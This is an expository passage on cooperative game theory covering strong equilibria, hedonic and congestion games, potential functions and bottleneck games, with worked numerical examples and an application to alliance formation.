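The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, partly because its only Nash equilibrium is inefficient. A game can also lack a strong equilibrium when every outcome is efficient. Suppose three players each name one of the others. If two players name each other, they form a pair and the third gets nothing. The payoffs are as follows.

| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
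|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 and 1 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each player names only one other, so at most one pair can form. A pair forms in six of the eight profiles. The payoffs add up to 15 in every profile, so all eight maximise welfare.

None of them is a strong equilibrium. If there is no pair, players 1 and 2 can name each other and get 9 and 6 instead of 5 each. If they are already a pair, players 2 and 3 can name each other instead, which raises player 2's payoff from 6 to 9 and player 3's from 0 to 6. Player 1 loses 9, which equals the combined gain of the other two. In the same way, players 3 and 1 can break up the pair of 2 and 3, and players 1 and 2 can break up the pair of 3 and 1.

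Three of the profiles are Nash equilibria. In one of them, players 1 and 2 name each other and player 3 names player 1. If player 2 alone switches to naming player 3, no pair forms and player 2's payoff falls from 6 to 5, so player 2 gains only if player 3 switches to naming player 2 at the same time. Neither would then gain by leaving the new pair, so this joint deviation also rules out the profile as a coalition-proof equilibrium.

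Randomising cannot produce a strong equilibrium in this game. Any two players can guarantee themselves 9 and 6 by naming each other, whatever the third player does. A distribution over profiles prevents this only if at least one of the two gets at least as much on average as they would in the pair.

- Suppose some player averages 9. That player's best pair must then form every time, and its lower earner would leave with the third player.
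- Suppose nobody averages 9. Each player is the lower earner in one of the three possible pairs, so each must average at least 6. This requires a total of 18, but only 15 is available.

The lack of a strong equilibrium doesn't depend on all the totals being equal. If each player got 5.5 when there was no pair, the two profiles without a pair would each total 16.5 and would be the only maximisers. Players 1 and 2 would still deviate together to get 9 and 6.

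If each player gets 6 when no pair forms, the total is 18, and one of the two profiles without a pair becomes a strong equilibrium. In that profile, player 1 names 2, player 2 names 3, and player 3 names 1. Forming any pair requires its lower earner to switch, and that player would still get 6. In the other profile, player 1 names 3, player 2 names 1, and player 3 names 2. Player 1 can then form a pair with player 2 by naming 2 instead, and gets 9. Both profiles have the same payoffs and maximise welfare, but the first is a strong equilibrium and the second is not even a Nash equilibrium, because stability also depends on which outcomes a coalition can reach from a profile.

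### Equal payoffs within groups

The original pairing game is unstable because partners divide their payoff unequally. Player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. If each pair shared the 15 equally, both partners would get 7.5. Every profile with a pair would then be a strong equilibrium, because the excluded player could not offer either partner anything better.

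Economists study this kind of problem with hedonic games, in which players divide into groups and care only about which group they are in. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, analyse games in which every member of a group $S$ gets the same non-negative payoff $U(S)$, as when business partners share profits equally or students get the same grade for a joint project. A division into groups is core stable if no set of players could form a new group in which they would all get more than they do now.

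Core stability corresponds to strong equilibrium in a naming game. Each player names a group that includes them, a group forms if all its members name it, and everyone else is alone. If all players name their own group in a core stable division, these choices form a strong equilibrium. Conversely, every strong equilibrium produces a core stable division, because any set of players who could do better together would deviate by all naming their new group.

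A stable division always exists when members get equal payoffs. Farrell and Scotchmer (1988), in *Partnerships*, established this for partnerships that divide their output equally. A simple procedure finds one:

1. Form the group with the highest value per member.
2. Remove its members.
3. Repeat with the remaining players until everyone has a group.

The members of the first group cannot do better in any other group, so none of them will join a deviation. The members of the second group could do better only with someone from the first, and so on. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, in *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, show that equal payoffs can be replaced by a weaker condition, that every set of players contains a group that all its members prefer to any other group within that set. In the pairing game, the set of all three players contains no such group.

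Caskurlu and Kizilkaya give another proof that uses a strong potential. They list the players' payoffs from highest to lowest and compare two lists by the first entry at which they differ. When a new group forms, the only players who can lose are those whose former partners have left to join it. Each such partner had the same payoff as the player left behind and now has a higher one, so the first change in the list is an increase, even if many players further down lose a lot. The division whose list ranks highest is stable and Pareto efficient, but it need not maximise $W$.

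Caskurlu and Kizilkaya also show how far the best stable outcome can fall below the maximum welfare. Suppose all $n$ players get 1 if they form a single group, player 1 gets $1 + \varepsilon$ alone, and every other group has a value of 0. The single group has the highest total, $n$. But player 1 gains $\varepsilon$ by leaving, and the others lose $n - 1$ between them. Player 1 is alone in every stable division, so the total is only $1 + \varepsilon$, slightly more than $1/n$ of the maximum.

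Every stable division achieves at least $1/n$ of the optimal welfare. If the optimum had more than $n$ times the welfare of a stable division, at least one player's payoff at the optimum would exceed the total payoff in the stable division. Everyone in that player's group at the optimum would get the same payoff, so they would all gain by forming that group, and the division would not be stable.

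A small crowding effect is enough to produce the same result as the example, where player 1's payoff collapses in any group except the largest. Suppose there are ten players, and members of any group without player 1 get 0. Player 1 gets 1.09 alone, and each additional member lowers the payoff of everyone in the group by 0.01. All ten players together get 1 each, for a total of 10. Player 1 gains 0.09 by leaving, and the other nine lose 9 in total.

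This version satisfies a standard diminishing-returns condition, in which a new member adds at least as much value to a group as to any larger group containing it. Caskurlu and Eser (2025) prove in *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* that the worst-case gap is still a factor of $n$ under this condition.

Stability can reduce total welfare by almost half even when no single player is exceptional. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) gives an example with four players in a line, whose payoffs depend on the value of their links to others in their group. If each end player pairs with their neighbour, everyone gets 1 and the total is 4. But the link between the middle two is worth slightly more, so they leave their partners and pair up with each other. This is the only stable outcome, and its total is slightly above 2. If all three links had the same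 value, both arrangements would be stable.

In business partnerships, equal sharing can keep productive groups from forming. Suppose an able worker produces 10 alone, a less able one produces 2, and together they produce 16. Equal shares would give them 8 each, so the able worker prefers to work alone and the total falls from 16 to 12. A split of 11 and 5 would make both better off than working alone. Farrell and Scotchmer find that equal sharing makes partnerships inefficiently small when people differ in ability.

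Stable divisions also tend to be much easier to find than optimal ones. The procedure above is fast relative to the length of the list of viable groups and guarantees at least $1/n$ of the maximum welfare. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially larger share in every game of this kind. But if groups can have at most two members, standard matching algorithms find the optimum efficiently.

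### Strong equilibria with low welfare

A strong equilibrium can fail to maximise welfare even when no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. In the following game, each of two players chooses whether to help the other.

| | Help | Don't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 3, 3 | 2, 9 |
| **Don't help** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

Not helping is better for each player whatever the other does, so neither helps. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players also cannot both gain by deviating together from this outcome. If both help, each gets 3 instead of 4. If only one helps, that player's payoff falls from 4 to 2. Neither player helping is therefore the only strong equilibrium, and its total payoff is 8, while the maximum is 11.

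The two players could reach the welfare maximum together, but the one who helps would refuse. If the other player could hand over 3 of their 9, the helper would get 5 and the other player 6, and both would agree to the move. When coalitions can make such transfers, an outcome is stable exactly when it meets the sum-strong condition, which only a welfare-maximising outcome can meet. Bachrach and colleagues observe that stable outcomes are then even less likely to exist.

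Without transfers, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Replacing each 9 in the table with 99 raises the maximum to 101 and leaves the strong equilibrium at 8. Bachrach and colleagues show that two conditions rule this out when payoffs are non-negative:

- A player's participation never lowers total welfare.
- Each player gets at least their marginal contribution, meaning the amount by which welfare would fall if they did not take part.

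Every strong equilibrium then has at least half the maximum welfare. To see why, let $s$ be a strong equilibrium and $s^*$ a welfare maximiser. If all players switched to $s^*$, at least one would not gain, and we call that one player 1. If everyone except player 1 switched, at least one of them would not gain, and we call that one player 2. We continue until every player has a number.

Let $x^k$ be the profile in which players 1 to $k - 1$ stay at $s$ and the rest switch to $s^*$. Player $k$ does not gain from this switch, so $u_k(s) \ge u_k(x^k)$. The two conditions together imply that

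$$u_k(x^k) \ge W(x^k) - W(x^{k+1}).$$

This is because player $k$ gets at least the welfare that would be lost without them, and adding them back with their old action cannot lower welfare. Adding the inequalities for all players cancels every intermediate term and leaves

$$W(s) \ge W(s^*) - W(s),$$

so $W(s)$ is at least half of $W(s^*)$. In the same class of games, a Nash equilibrium may have only $1/n$ of the maximum.

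The group-formation example with a payoff of $1 + \varepsilon$ fails the second condition. Each member of the full group gets 1, but if any one of them dropped out, the total would fall by at least $n - 1 - \varepsilon$.

A game can also have some strong equilibria that are optimal and others that are much worse. In the scheduling games that Andelman and colleagues study, at least one assignment that minimises the load on the busiest machine is always a strong equilibrium. But with $m$ machines, the busiest machine's load in the worst strong equilibrium can be $m$ times that minimum, though never more than $2m - 1$ times.

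## Potential functions that track groups

Proofs that scheduling games always have a strong equilibrium use a function that improves with every profitable deviation by a coalition. The total payoff $W$ cannot serve this purpose, because it may fall when a coalition gains. The best-known potential functions account only for deviations by single players, so a group may still gain by leaving a profile that maximises one.

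### Exact potentials

An exact potential is a single function $P$ whose change equals the mover's change in payoff whenever one player moves:

$$P(t_i, s_{-i}) - P(s) = u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s).$$

No player can gain by deviating alone from a profile that maximises the potential $P$, because the gain would raise $P$ above its maximum. Every finite game with an exact potential therefore has a Nash equilibrium in pure actions.

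Rosenthal used this idea in 1973 to study congestion games. Each player chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route. All users of a facility get the same payoff from it, which depends only on how many of them there are, and a player's total payoff is the sum over the facilities they use. If facility $r$ pays $w_r(k)$ to each of $k$ users, and $n_r(s)$ players use it at profile $s$, an exact potential is

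$$P(s) = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r(s)} w_r(k).$$

A player who joins a facility as its $k$-th user gets $w_r(k)$ from it, and the sum grows by that amount. A player who leaves removes the last term, which equals the payoff they were getting from the facility. Van Megen and colleagues credit Monderer and Shapley with the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game.

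The Prisoner's Dilemma has an exact potential but no strong equilibrium, as Andelman and colleagues point out. With the payoffs used earlier, the potential $P$ can be 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. If both switch from defecting to cooperating, each gains 2 but $P$ falls by 3. Suppose the row player switches first. Row loses 1 by switching, and column then loses 2 by switching too, which accounts for the whole change in $P$. But row's switch also raises column's payoff by 4, and column's switch raises row's by 3. An exact potential leaves out these effects of one member's move on another's payoff, and they can make a joint deviation profitable.

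### Paying players their marginal contribution

A designer can turn any objective $f$ into an exact potential by paying each player their marginal contribution, which is the amount by which $f$ would fall if they did not take part:

$$u_i(s) = f(s) - f(s \text{ without player } i).$$

The second term depends on the other players' actions but not on player $i$'s. When player $i$ moves alone, their payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as $f$, so any profile that maximises $f$ is a Nash equilibrium. But a coalition may gain by lowering the second term.

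For example, suppose the objective is the number of items that two players cover between them. Player 1 can cover $\{x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, y_1\}$ or only $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Player 2 can cover $\{x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, y_2\}$ or only $\{x_3, x_4\}$. A player's marginal contribution is the number of items that they alone cover.

| Player 1's set | Player 2's set | Items covered | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
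| Large | Large | 6 | 1, 1 |
| Large | Small | 5 | 3, 0 |
| Small | Large | 5 | 0, 3 |
| Small | Small | 4 | 2, 2 |

Coverage is highest when both players choose their large sets, and this is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, because the sets overlap everywhere except at $y_1$ and $y_2$. If both switch to their small sets, the overlap disappears and each gets 2, while coverage falls from 6 to 4. The coverage maximiser is therefore not a strong equilibrium, and the game has none. If the designer instead set each player's payoff to the full coverage, the same deviation would lower each payoff by 2, and the maximiser would be a strong equilibrium.

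### Strong potentials and cycles

A finite game has a strong potential exactly when profitable deviations by coalitions cannot form a cycle. The earlier proof defines the potential of each profile as the length of the longest sequence of such deviations that ends there.

Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, counts the steps that remain instead. The paper deals with moves by single players, but the same construction works for coalitions:

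$$P(s) = -(\text{length of the longest sequence that starts at } s).$$

The value is 0 exactly when no coalition can profitably leave a profile, so this potential is highest at every strong equilibrium.

The construction does not help show that a particular game has a strong equilibrium, because it requires already knowing that there are no cycles. A useful potential has to come from the structure of the game. In some settings it is $W$ itself. Demuynck, Herings and Seel (2023), in *Potentials in Social Environments*, extend potentials to settings described by a set of states and a rule for which coalitions can move between them. One of their examples is an exchange economy, in which groups of people trade goods. A trade does not affect anyone outside the group, so every trade that benefits its participants raises the total payoff. An allocation that maximises $W$ is therefore stable against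 all further trades.

A game can have a strong equilibrium without having a strong potential. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or stop:

- If both stop, each gets 10.
- If only one stops, both get 0.
- If neither stops, the row player wins 1 from the column player when their choices match, and loses 1 when they differ.

Both players stopping is a strong equilibrium because it gives each of them 10, the most either can get. But if the players start at heads and heads, column gains by switching to tails, then row gains by switching to tails, then column gains by returning to heads, and then row gains by returning to heads. These deviations form a cycle, so no strong potential exists.

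Milchtaich also studies weak potentials, which only need to rise with at least one of the profitable moves available at each unstable profile. When coalitions can move, the game above has a weak potential that equals 1 when both players stop and 0 otherwise. From any other profile, the pair can gain by both stopping, which raises the potential. In a finite game, a weak potential exists exactly when, from every profile, some sequence of profitable moves leads to an equilibrium. But players who make other profitable moves may cycle forever, which cannot happen with a strong potential.

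### Crowding games

In a crowding game, each player chooses one facility from a common list, and a facility never becomes more attractive when another player joins it. Van Megen and colleagues give the example of bees choosing flowers, where more bees on a flower means less nectar for each. They assume that all users of a facility get the same payoff, so the games are congestion games with an exact potential. They prove that in these games the sets of Nash equilibria, strong equilibria and profiles with the highest potential are identical.

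To see why every Nash equilibrium is strong, suppose a coalition could profitably deviate from one.

1. No facility can end up with more users than before. If it did, some member must have moved there. That player could have done at least as well by moving there alone, which is not profitable at a Nash equilibrium.
2. The number of players is fixed, so every facility must keep the same number of users. The members have only exchanged places.
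3. The member who had the highest payoff has therefore taken a place that paid another member no more than that. This member does not gain, so the deviation was not profitable.

Each facility in these games can be thought of as having a first place worth $w_r(1)$, a second worth $w_r(2)$ and so on. The potential is the total value of the occupied places, so it is highest when the $n$ players fill the $n$ most valuable places.

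This total generally differs from $W$. Suppose two players choose between facility $f$, which gives 4 to a lone user and 2 each to two users, and facility $g$, which always gives each user 1. The total payoff is 5 if they split up and 4 if they share $f$. But a player at $g$ can gain 1 by joining $f$, so sharing $f$ is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strong. The potential is $4 + 2 = 6$ when they share $f$ and $4 + 1 = 5$ when they split up, because the potential includes the second user's payoff of 2 at $f$ but not the first user's loss of 2. The loss in welfare can be arbitrarily large. If $f$ gave 100 to a lone user and still gave 2 each to two users, splitting up would give a total of 101, while the only strong equilibrium would still give 4.

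Setting payoffs equal to marginal contributions corrects this. In the example, a second user adds nothing to the total payoff from $f$, so each sharer would get 0, and splitting up would be a strong equilibrium. More generally, if $w_r(k)$ is the amount that the $k$-th user of a facility adds to the objective, the potential equals the objective up to a constant. If these amounts also never rise with $k$, the result of van Megen and colleagues applies, and the strong equilibria are exactly the profiles that maximise the objective. The same payoff rule fails in the coverage example because players there choose sets of items instead of a single facility.

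Each assumption matters. Van Megen and colleagues consider three players and two facilities, where $f$ gives each user 4, 0 or 5 when it has one, two or three users, and $g$ gives 4, 2 or 0. If all three use $f$, they get 5 each, and this profile is both the welfare maximum and the only strong equilibrium. But the potential is 9 there and 10 when one player uses $f$ and two use $g$. The payoffs are then 4, 2 and 2. No player gains by moving alone, but all three would gain by using $f$ together.

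If different players can use different facilities, every Nash equilibrium is still strong, but not all of them maximise the potential. In another of van Megen and colleagues' examples, with five players, one strong equilibrium has a potential of 12 and a total payoff of 8, while another has a potential of 13 and a total payoff of 10. The players cannot leave the worse equilibrium because one of them would have to make room for another without gaining anything.

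#### Players with different tastes

Konishi, Le Breton and Weber proved in the 1990s that a crowding game with a common list of facilities has a strong equilibrium even if the players value the facilities differently. When they do, a Nash equilibrium may not be strong. Suppose each of two players gets 2 from using their favourite facility alone, 1 from using the other alone, and $-1$ from sharing either. If their favourites differ and each player is at the other's favourite, neither can gain by moving alone, but both gain by swapping.

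*Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable* (Milchtaich, 1998) gives a short proof that some equilibrium avoids this problem. If a coalition profitably deviates from a Nash equilibrium, its members can, as before, only have exchanged places, so every facility has the same number of users and the outsiders are unaffected. The coalition's members gain, so nobody is worse off, and no facility offers a newcomer more than before. The new profile is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

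There is a Nash equilibrium that no other improves on in this way, because there are finitely many Nash equilibria and such improvements cannot form a cycle. No coalition can profitably deviate from it, so it is a strong equilibrium. The argument assumes that a pure Nash equilibrium exists, which Milchtaich and Konishi's group each proved independently.

These games generally have no potential. *Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions* (1996) shows that players who take turns choosing best replies may cycle, although from any profile, at least one sequence of best replies leads to a Nash equilibrium. The existence of a strong equilibrium in this class therefore does not depend on a strong potential.

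The results do not extend to strictly strong equilibria, which must also resist deviations that help some coalition members and leave the others no worse off. Such equilibria may not exist even when all players have the same tastes. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, find a weaker guarantee for games in which each player wants the least crowded facility available to them. For any fixed division of the players into groups, some equilibrium resists these deviations by single players, by each group and by all players together.

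### Routes through a network

Strong equilibria can disappear when players use several facilities and add up their payoffs. Suppose two drivers make a two-stage journey. At each stage, each driver chooses between road $f$, which is worth 4 to a lone user and 2 to each of two users, and road $g$, which is always worth 1.

Road $f$ is better for a driver at each stage, whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium they share it twice and get 4 each. If they instead took turns using $f$ alone, each would get $4 + 1 = 5$. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, even though sharing $f$ is a strong equilibrium of each stage on its own. In a single stage, the driver who gives up $f$ gets nothing in return, but over two stages each driver can give it up once in exchange for having it alone once.

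Holzman and Law-Yone worked out which sets of routes allow such exchanges. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, describe their result for players who all travel between the same two points, on roads whose costs never fall as more players use them. A network guarantees a strong equilibrium, whatever the cost functions, exactly when it is extension-parallel. Such a network is built up from single roads by two operations:

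- Two networks can be joined in parallel, so that travellers use one or the other.
- Two networks can be joined in series, so that travellers use one after the other, but only if at least one of them is a single road.

The two-stage journey breaks the rule for joining in series because travellers have a choice at both stages. A game on such a network may have a strong equilibrium for some cost functions, but not for all.

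Holzman and Monderer extend the result to players with different origins and destinations. They also show that every Nash equilibrium on an extension-parallel network is strong when costs rise with use. When costs fall with use, as when players split the cost of building a road, a larger class of networks guarantees a strong equilibrium.

| Players' journeys | Costs rise with use | Costs fall with use |
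|---|---|---|
| Same origin and destination | Extension-parallel | All networks |
| Same origin, any destinations | Extension-parallel | Series-parallel |
| Any origins and destinations | Extension-parallel | Multiextension-parallel |

Series-parallel networks allow any two networks to be joined in series, whereas multiextension-parallel networks require one of the two to consist of one or more roads running directly between the same two points. The two-stage journey belongs to both classes.

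The easiest case is when everyone makes the same journey and costs fall as more players share a road. If all players take the route with the lowest cost when everybody uses it, each has the lowest cost they could have at any profile, so the outcome maximises welfare and is a strong equilibrium. Other Nash equilibria may not be strong. In an example from Holzman and Monderer, two roads each cost 2 for a lone user, but when two players share a road, one road costs them nothing and the other costs them 1 each. Sharing the second road is a Nash equilibrium, but both players would gain by moving together to the first.

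If costs rise with the number of users on some roads and fall on others, even two players and two roads can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the first road costs 0 for a lone user and 2 each for two users, and the second costs 3 for a lone user and 1 each for two. Whatever the other player does, the first road has the lower cost, so both players use it at a cost of 2 each, although the cost would be only 1 each if both used the second.

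Liu and colleagues report that Holzman and Law-Yone also found efficient algorithms for computing strong equilibria in congestion games that meet certain conditions. Without such conditions, the task can be much harder. In *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, Hoefer and Skopalik show that several problems of finding and recognising strong equilibria are computationally hard, even in classes of congestion games that look simple.

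### Bottleneck games

The drivers in the two-stage journey gain by taking turns because each adds up the payoffs from the two stages. If each cared only about the worse stage, sharing $f$ twice would be worth 2 and taking turns only 1, so they would not deviate.

In *Strong equilibria in games with the lexicographical improvement property*, Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2012) prove that this kind of preference always leads to a strong equilibrium if crowding is harmful. In a bottleneck congestion game, a player's cost is the cost of the most expensive facility they use, as in a data network, where the slowest link on a path limits the speed of the whole connection. A facility's cost may depend on who uses it as well as on how many do, but an additional user must never lower it. Players may have any sets of facilities available to them, so the shape of the network does not matter.

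The proof compares sorted lists by the first entry at which they differ, as in the earlier proof for groups with equal payoffs. Here the lists contain the players' costs from highest to lowest, so $(4, 4, 4)$ is smaller than $(5, 1, 1)$. A game has the lexicographical improvement property if every profitable deviation by a coalition makes such a list smaller. The list may instead contain other non-negative numbers that depend on the profile.

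Suppose a coalition profitably deviates in a bottleneck game, and let $c$ be the highest cost that any member had before.

1. Every member gains, so every member's new cost is below $c$.
2. Consider an outsider whose cost has risen. The outsider still uses the same facilities, so the one that now determines their cost must have gained a user, who belongs to the coalition.
3. That member's new cost is at least the cost of this facility, and it is below $c$. The outsider's new cost is therefore below $c$ too.

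Every player whose cost rises still ends up below $c$, and at least one member's cost falls from $c$ to below it. The sorted list therefore becomes smaller, so the profile with the smallest list is a strong equilibrium. Step 3 fails when each player's cost is a sum, because an outsider may have other costs that the member does not share.

The property is equivalent to having a strong potential. A strong potential is in effect a list with one entry, with the sign reversed for costs. Conversely, Harks and his co-authors turn a longer list into a single number by raising each entry to a power $M$, large enough that the largest entries dominate, and adding the results. In the example above, changing the costs from $(5, 1, 1)$ to $(4, 4, 4)$ raises their sum from 7 to 12 but lowers the sum of their fifth powers from 3,127 to 3,072. Because a finite game has only finitely many profitable deviations,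 a single power works for all of them.

The profile with the smallest list of costs also minimises the highest cost that any player bears. It is fully Pareto efficient, because a change that helped one player and hurt nobody would make the list smaller. Harks and colleagues show that it is also fair, in the sense that reducing one player's cost would either raise the cost of another player whose cost was already at least as high, or raise a lower-cost player's cost to at least the first player's original level.

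However, the total cost can be almost $n$ times the minimum. Suppose one of ten players chooses between two outcomes. In the first, that player's cost is 10 and everyone else's is 0. In the second, all ten players have a cost of 9. The player prefers the second, which raises the total from 10 to 90. The second outcome also has the smaller sorted list, since its highest cost is 9 instead of 10. Harks and colleagues prove that, in games where the list of players' costs has the lexicographical improvement property, $n$ is the worst possible ratio of total cost to the minimum for the best strong equilibrium, while the ratio for the worst strong equilibrium can be arbitrarily large.

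Minimising different lists can also lead to different equilibria. Harks and colleagues describe a two-player network with three kinds of strong equilibrium. One has the smallest list of players' costs, and another has the smallest list of facility costs. The third minimises neither list, so a search for minimisers alone would miss it.

### Minimising the total load in scheduling games

Scheduling games are bottleneck games in which each job uses a single machine. Andelman and colleagues had already proved that these games have strong equilibria by comparing sorted lists of machine loads. The assignment with the smallest list minimises the load on the busiest machine, but it may not minimise the sum of the players' costs.

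Suppose there are two identical machines, one job of size 4 and six jobs of size 1. Each job's cost is the load on its machine. The table shows the total cost for different numbers of small jobs placed with the large one. Placing more than three there raises the total cost further.

| Small jobs with the large job | Loads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 6 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 35 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 34 |
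| 3 | 7 and 3 | 37 |

The lowest total is 34, with loads of 6 and 4, because only three jobs are on the busier machine. But this assignment is not a Nash equilibrium, since a small job on that machine can lower its own cost from 6 to 5 by moving to the other one. The move also lowers the cost of the two jobs left behind by 1 each, but it raises the cost of the four jobs on the other machine by 1 each, so the total rises to 35.

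The resulting assignment, with loads of 5 and 5, is a strong equilibrium. Each member of a deviating coalition would have to end up on a machine with a load below 5. The loads add up to 10, so at most one machine can be below 5, and anyone who moves would have to move to it, raising its load above 5. The assignment that minimises the highest load is therefore stable here, while the welfare maximiser, meaning the assignment with the lowest total cost, is not.

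### How far the bottleneck result extends

*Strong equilibrium in games with common and complementary local utilities* (Kukushkin, 2014) extends the result to games in which players choose both which facilities to use and how to use them. All users of a facility get the same payoff from it, which may depend on their identities and actions. A player's overall payoff is the lowest payoff from any facility they use. If additional users never raise the payoff from a facility, profitable deviations cannot form a cycle, and a finite game has a strong equilibrium.

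Kukushkin also proves that the minimum is essentially the only rule that guarantees a strong equilibrium in general. Suppose players combine the payoffs from several facilities using a continuous rule, and their overall payoff rises whenever all of its parts do. For any rule other than the minimum or an increasing function of it, there is a congestion game with harmful crowding in which no Nash equilibrium is even weakly Pareto efficient, so the game has no strong equilibrium. This rules out adding payoffs, so results for congestion games with sums need restrictions on the players' choices, such as those of Holzman and Law-Yone.

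The assumption about crowding is necessary too. In one of Kukushkin's examples, two players can each support a joint project $c$ or withdraw from it:

- Player 1 uses either all three facilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ or only $a$, while player 2 uses either all three or only $b$.
- Facilities $a$ and $b$ each pay 1 to a lone user and 3 each to two users.
- Facility $c$ pays 0 to a lone user and 2 each to two users.

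If both players use everything, each gets 2, the payoff from $c$. If one withdraws, that player gets 3 and the other, now alone at $c$, gets 0. If both withdraw, each gets 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so there is no strong equilibrium, even though both players care only about their worst facility.

Kukushkin shows that a finite game always has a strong equilibrium if additional users are never harmful and each player's payoff is the highest payoff from any facility they use. The proof compares sorted lists of payoffs, starting with the best-off player instead of the worst-off.

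## Games of pairwise ties

In a crowding game, a player's payoff depends on how many others use the same facility. When countries join alliances or people choose where to live, who the others are often matters more than how many there are. Konishi and colleagues study such choices with additive dyadic games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of a term for their own choice and a term for each of the other players.

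In the version they call basic, every player chooses one option from a common list. Player $i$ has a private value $v_i(a)$ for each option $a$, and a tie $p_{ij}$ to each other player $j$, which may be positive, negative or zero. The payoff is

$$u_i(s) = v_i(s_i) + \sum_{j \ne i,\; s_j = s_i} p_{ij}.$$

A tie counts only when both players choose the same option, and its value does not depend on which option they choose. A very low private value can represent an option that a player cannot use.

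Ties are also symmetric, so $p_{ij} = p_{ji}$. Without this assumption, there may be no equilibrium. Le Breton, Shapoval and Weber (2020), in *A Game-Theoretical Model of the Landscape Theory*, give an example with two players, where the first wants to be with the second but the second wants to be apart. Whatever they choose, one of them will want to move.

### Counting ties once or twice

These games have an exact potential, which adds up all private values and counts each tie between players at the same option once:

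$$F(s) = \sum_i v_i(s_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\}:\; s_i = s_j} p_{ij}.$$

When one player switches options, $F$ loses that player's private value and ties at the old option and gains those at the new one. The player's payoff changes by the same amount, so a profile that maximises $F$ is a Nash equilibrium.

Social welfare $W$ counts each tie twice, because both players benefit from it:

$$W(s) = \sum_i v_i(s_i) + 2\sum_{\{i,j\}:\; s_i = s_j} p_{ij}.$$

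If all private values are zero, $F = W/2$. The same profiles then maximise both functions, so every welfare maximiser is a Nash equilibrium.

With private values, the maximisers of $F$ and $W$ can differ. Suppose two friends choose between phone networks $a$ and $b$, and each gets 2 from being on the same network as the other. The first friend has a private value of 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, while the second has 5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Welfare is highest when both choose $a$, with payoffs of 2 and 7. But the first friend gains 1 by switching to $b$, and the second then loses 2. The switch raises $F$ from 7 to 8 and lowers $W$ from 9 to 8.

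### Ties inside a coalition

When several players move together, the change in $F$ may differ from their total gain. Suppose a coalition $S$ deviates from $s$ to $t$. At either profile, let $V_S$ be the sum of the members' private values, $X_S$ the value of their ties to outsiders who choose the same option as they do, and $I_S$ the value of ties between members who choose the same option, counting each tie once.

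The members' payoffs add up to $V_S + X_S + 2I_S$, because each internal tie benefits two of them. The same items contribute only $V_S + X_S + I_S$ to $F$. The rest of $F$ consists of the outsiders' private values and their ties to one another, which the deviation does not affect. Therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S}\big[u_i(t) - u_i(s)\big] = \big[F(t) - F(s)\big] + \big[I_S(t) - I_S(s)\big].$$

A coalition's total gain equals the change in $F$ plus the change in the value of ties between its members. *Coordination Games on Graphs* proves an equivalent identity for games in which every tie is worth 1 and there are no private values.

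A coalition can therefore profitably leave a maximiser of $F$ only if the value of its internal ties rises by at least as much as its total gain. This requires bringing together members who benefit from each other's company or separating members who don't.

### Two options

As before, a coalition can drop any members who keep their action. With only two options, all the remaining members switch to the other one. Two members are then together only if they started together, so the value of ties between members does not change. The members' total gain equals the change in $F$.

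$F$ therefore rises with every profitable deviation by a coalition, so it is a strong potential, and any profile that maximises it is a strong equilibrium. If private values are zero, then $W = 2F$, so the welfare maximiser is a strong equilibrium.

For example, suppose four players have no private values and the following ties:

- Players 1 and 2 have a tie of 3.
- Players 1 and 3 have a tie of 2, as do players 2 and 4.
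- Players 1 and 4 have a tie of −10, as do players 2 and 3.
- Players 3 and 4 have a tie of 0.

With two options, welfare is highest when players 1 and 3 choose one option and players 2 and 4 choose the other. Each player then gets 2. Players 1 and 2 would rather be together, but if player 1 joined player 2, player 4 would be there too. Players 2 and 3 could swap options, but player 3's payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

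Not every strong equilibrium maximises welfare, even with two options. The same game has another strong equilibrium, in which players 1 and 2 choose one option and players 3 and 4 choose the other, but its total payoff is 6 instead of 8.

#### Dividing countries into two blocs

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett used a two-option model of this kind to study European alliances before the Second World War. They estimated ties from factors such as ethnic conflicts, borders and history. Le Breton and colleagues report that Axelrod and Bennett found two divisions in which no single country would want to switch sides. One resembled the Axis and the Allies, while the other separated the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece from the rest of Europe. At least one of these divisions must maximise $F$ and therefore also withstands every coalition.

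Countries in these models differ in size, and a tie to a larger country matters more. If country $j$ has size $m_j$, it contributes $p_{ij} m_j$ to country $i$'s payoff, so the benefits within a pair are no longer equal. Multiplying each country's payoff by its own size makes these benefits equal again without changing which deviations are profitable. The two-option result then applies with $W$ defined as the size-weighted sum of payoffs.

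Castañeda Dower, Gokmen and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Cold War Produce Development Clusters in Africa?*, applied this model to African countries. They based the ties on geographic, genetic, linguistic and religious distances, shared borders and common colonisers. There are more than 140 trillion ways to divide the countries into two blocs, and the number of stable ones falls quickly as larger coalitions can deviate:

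- More than 80 divisions are Nash equilibria.
- Nine are 2-strong.
- Four are 3-strong.
- Two are 7-strong.
- One is a strong equilibrium, and it maximises size-weighted welfare.

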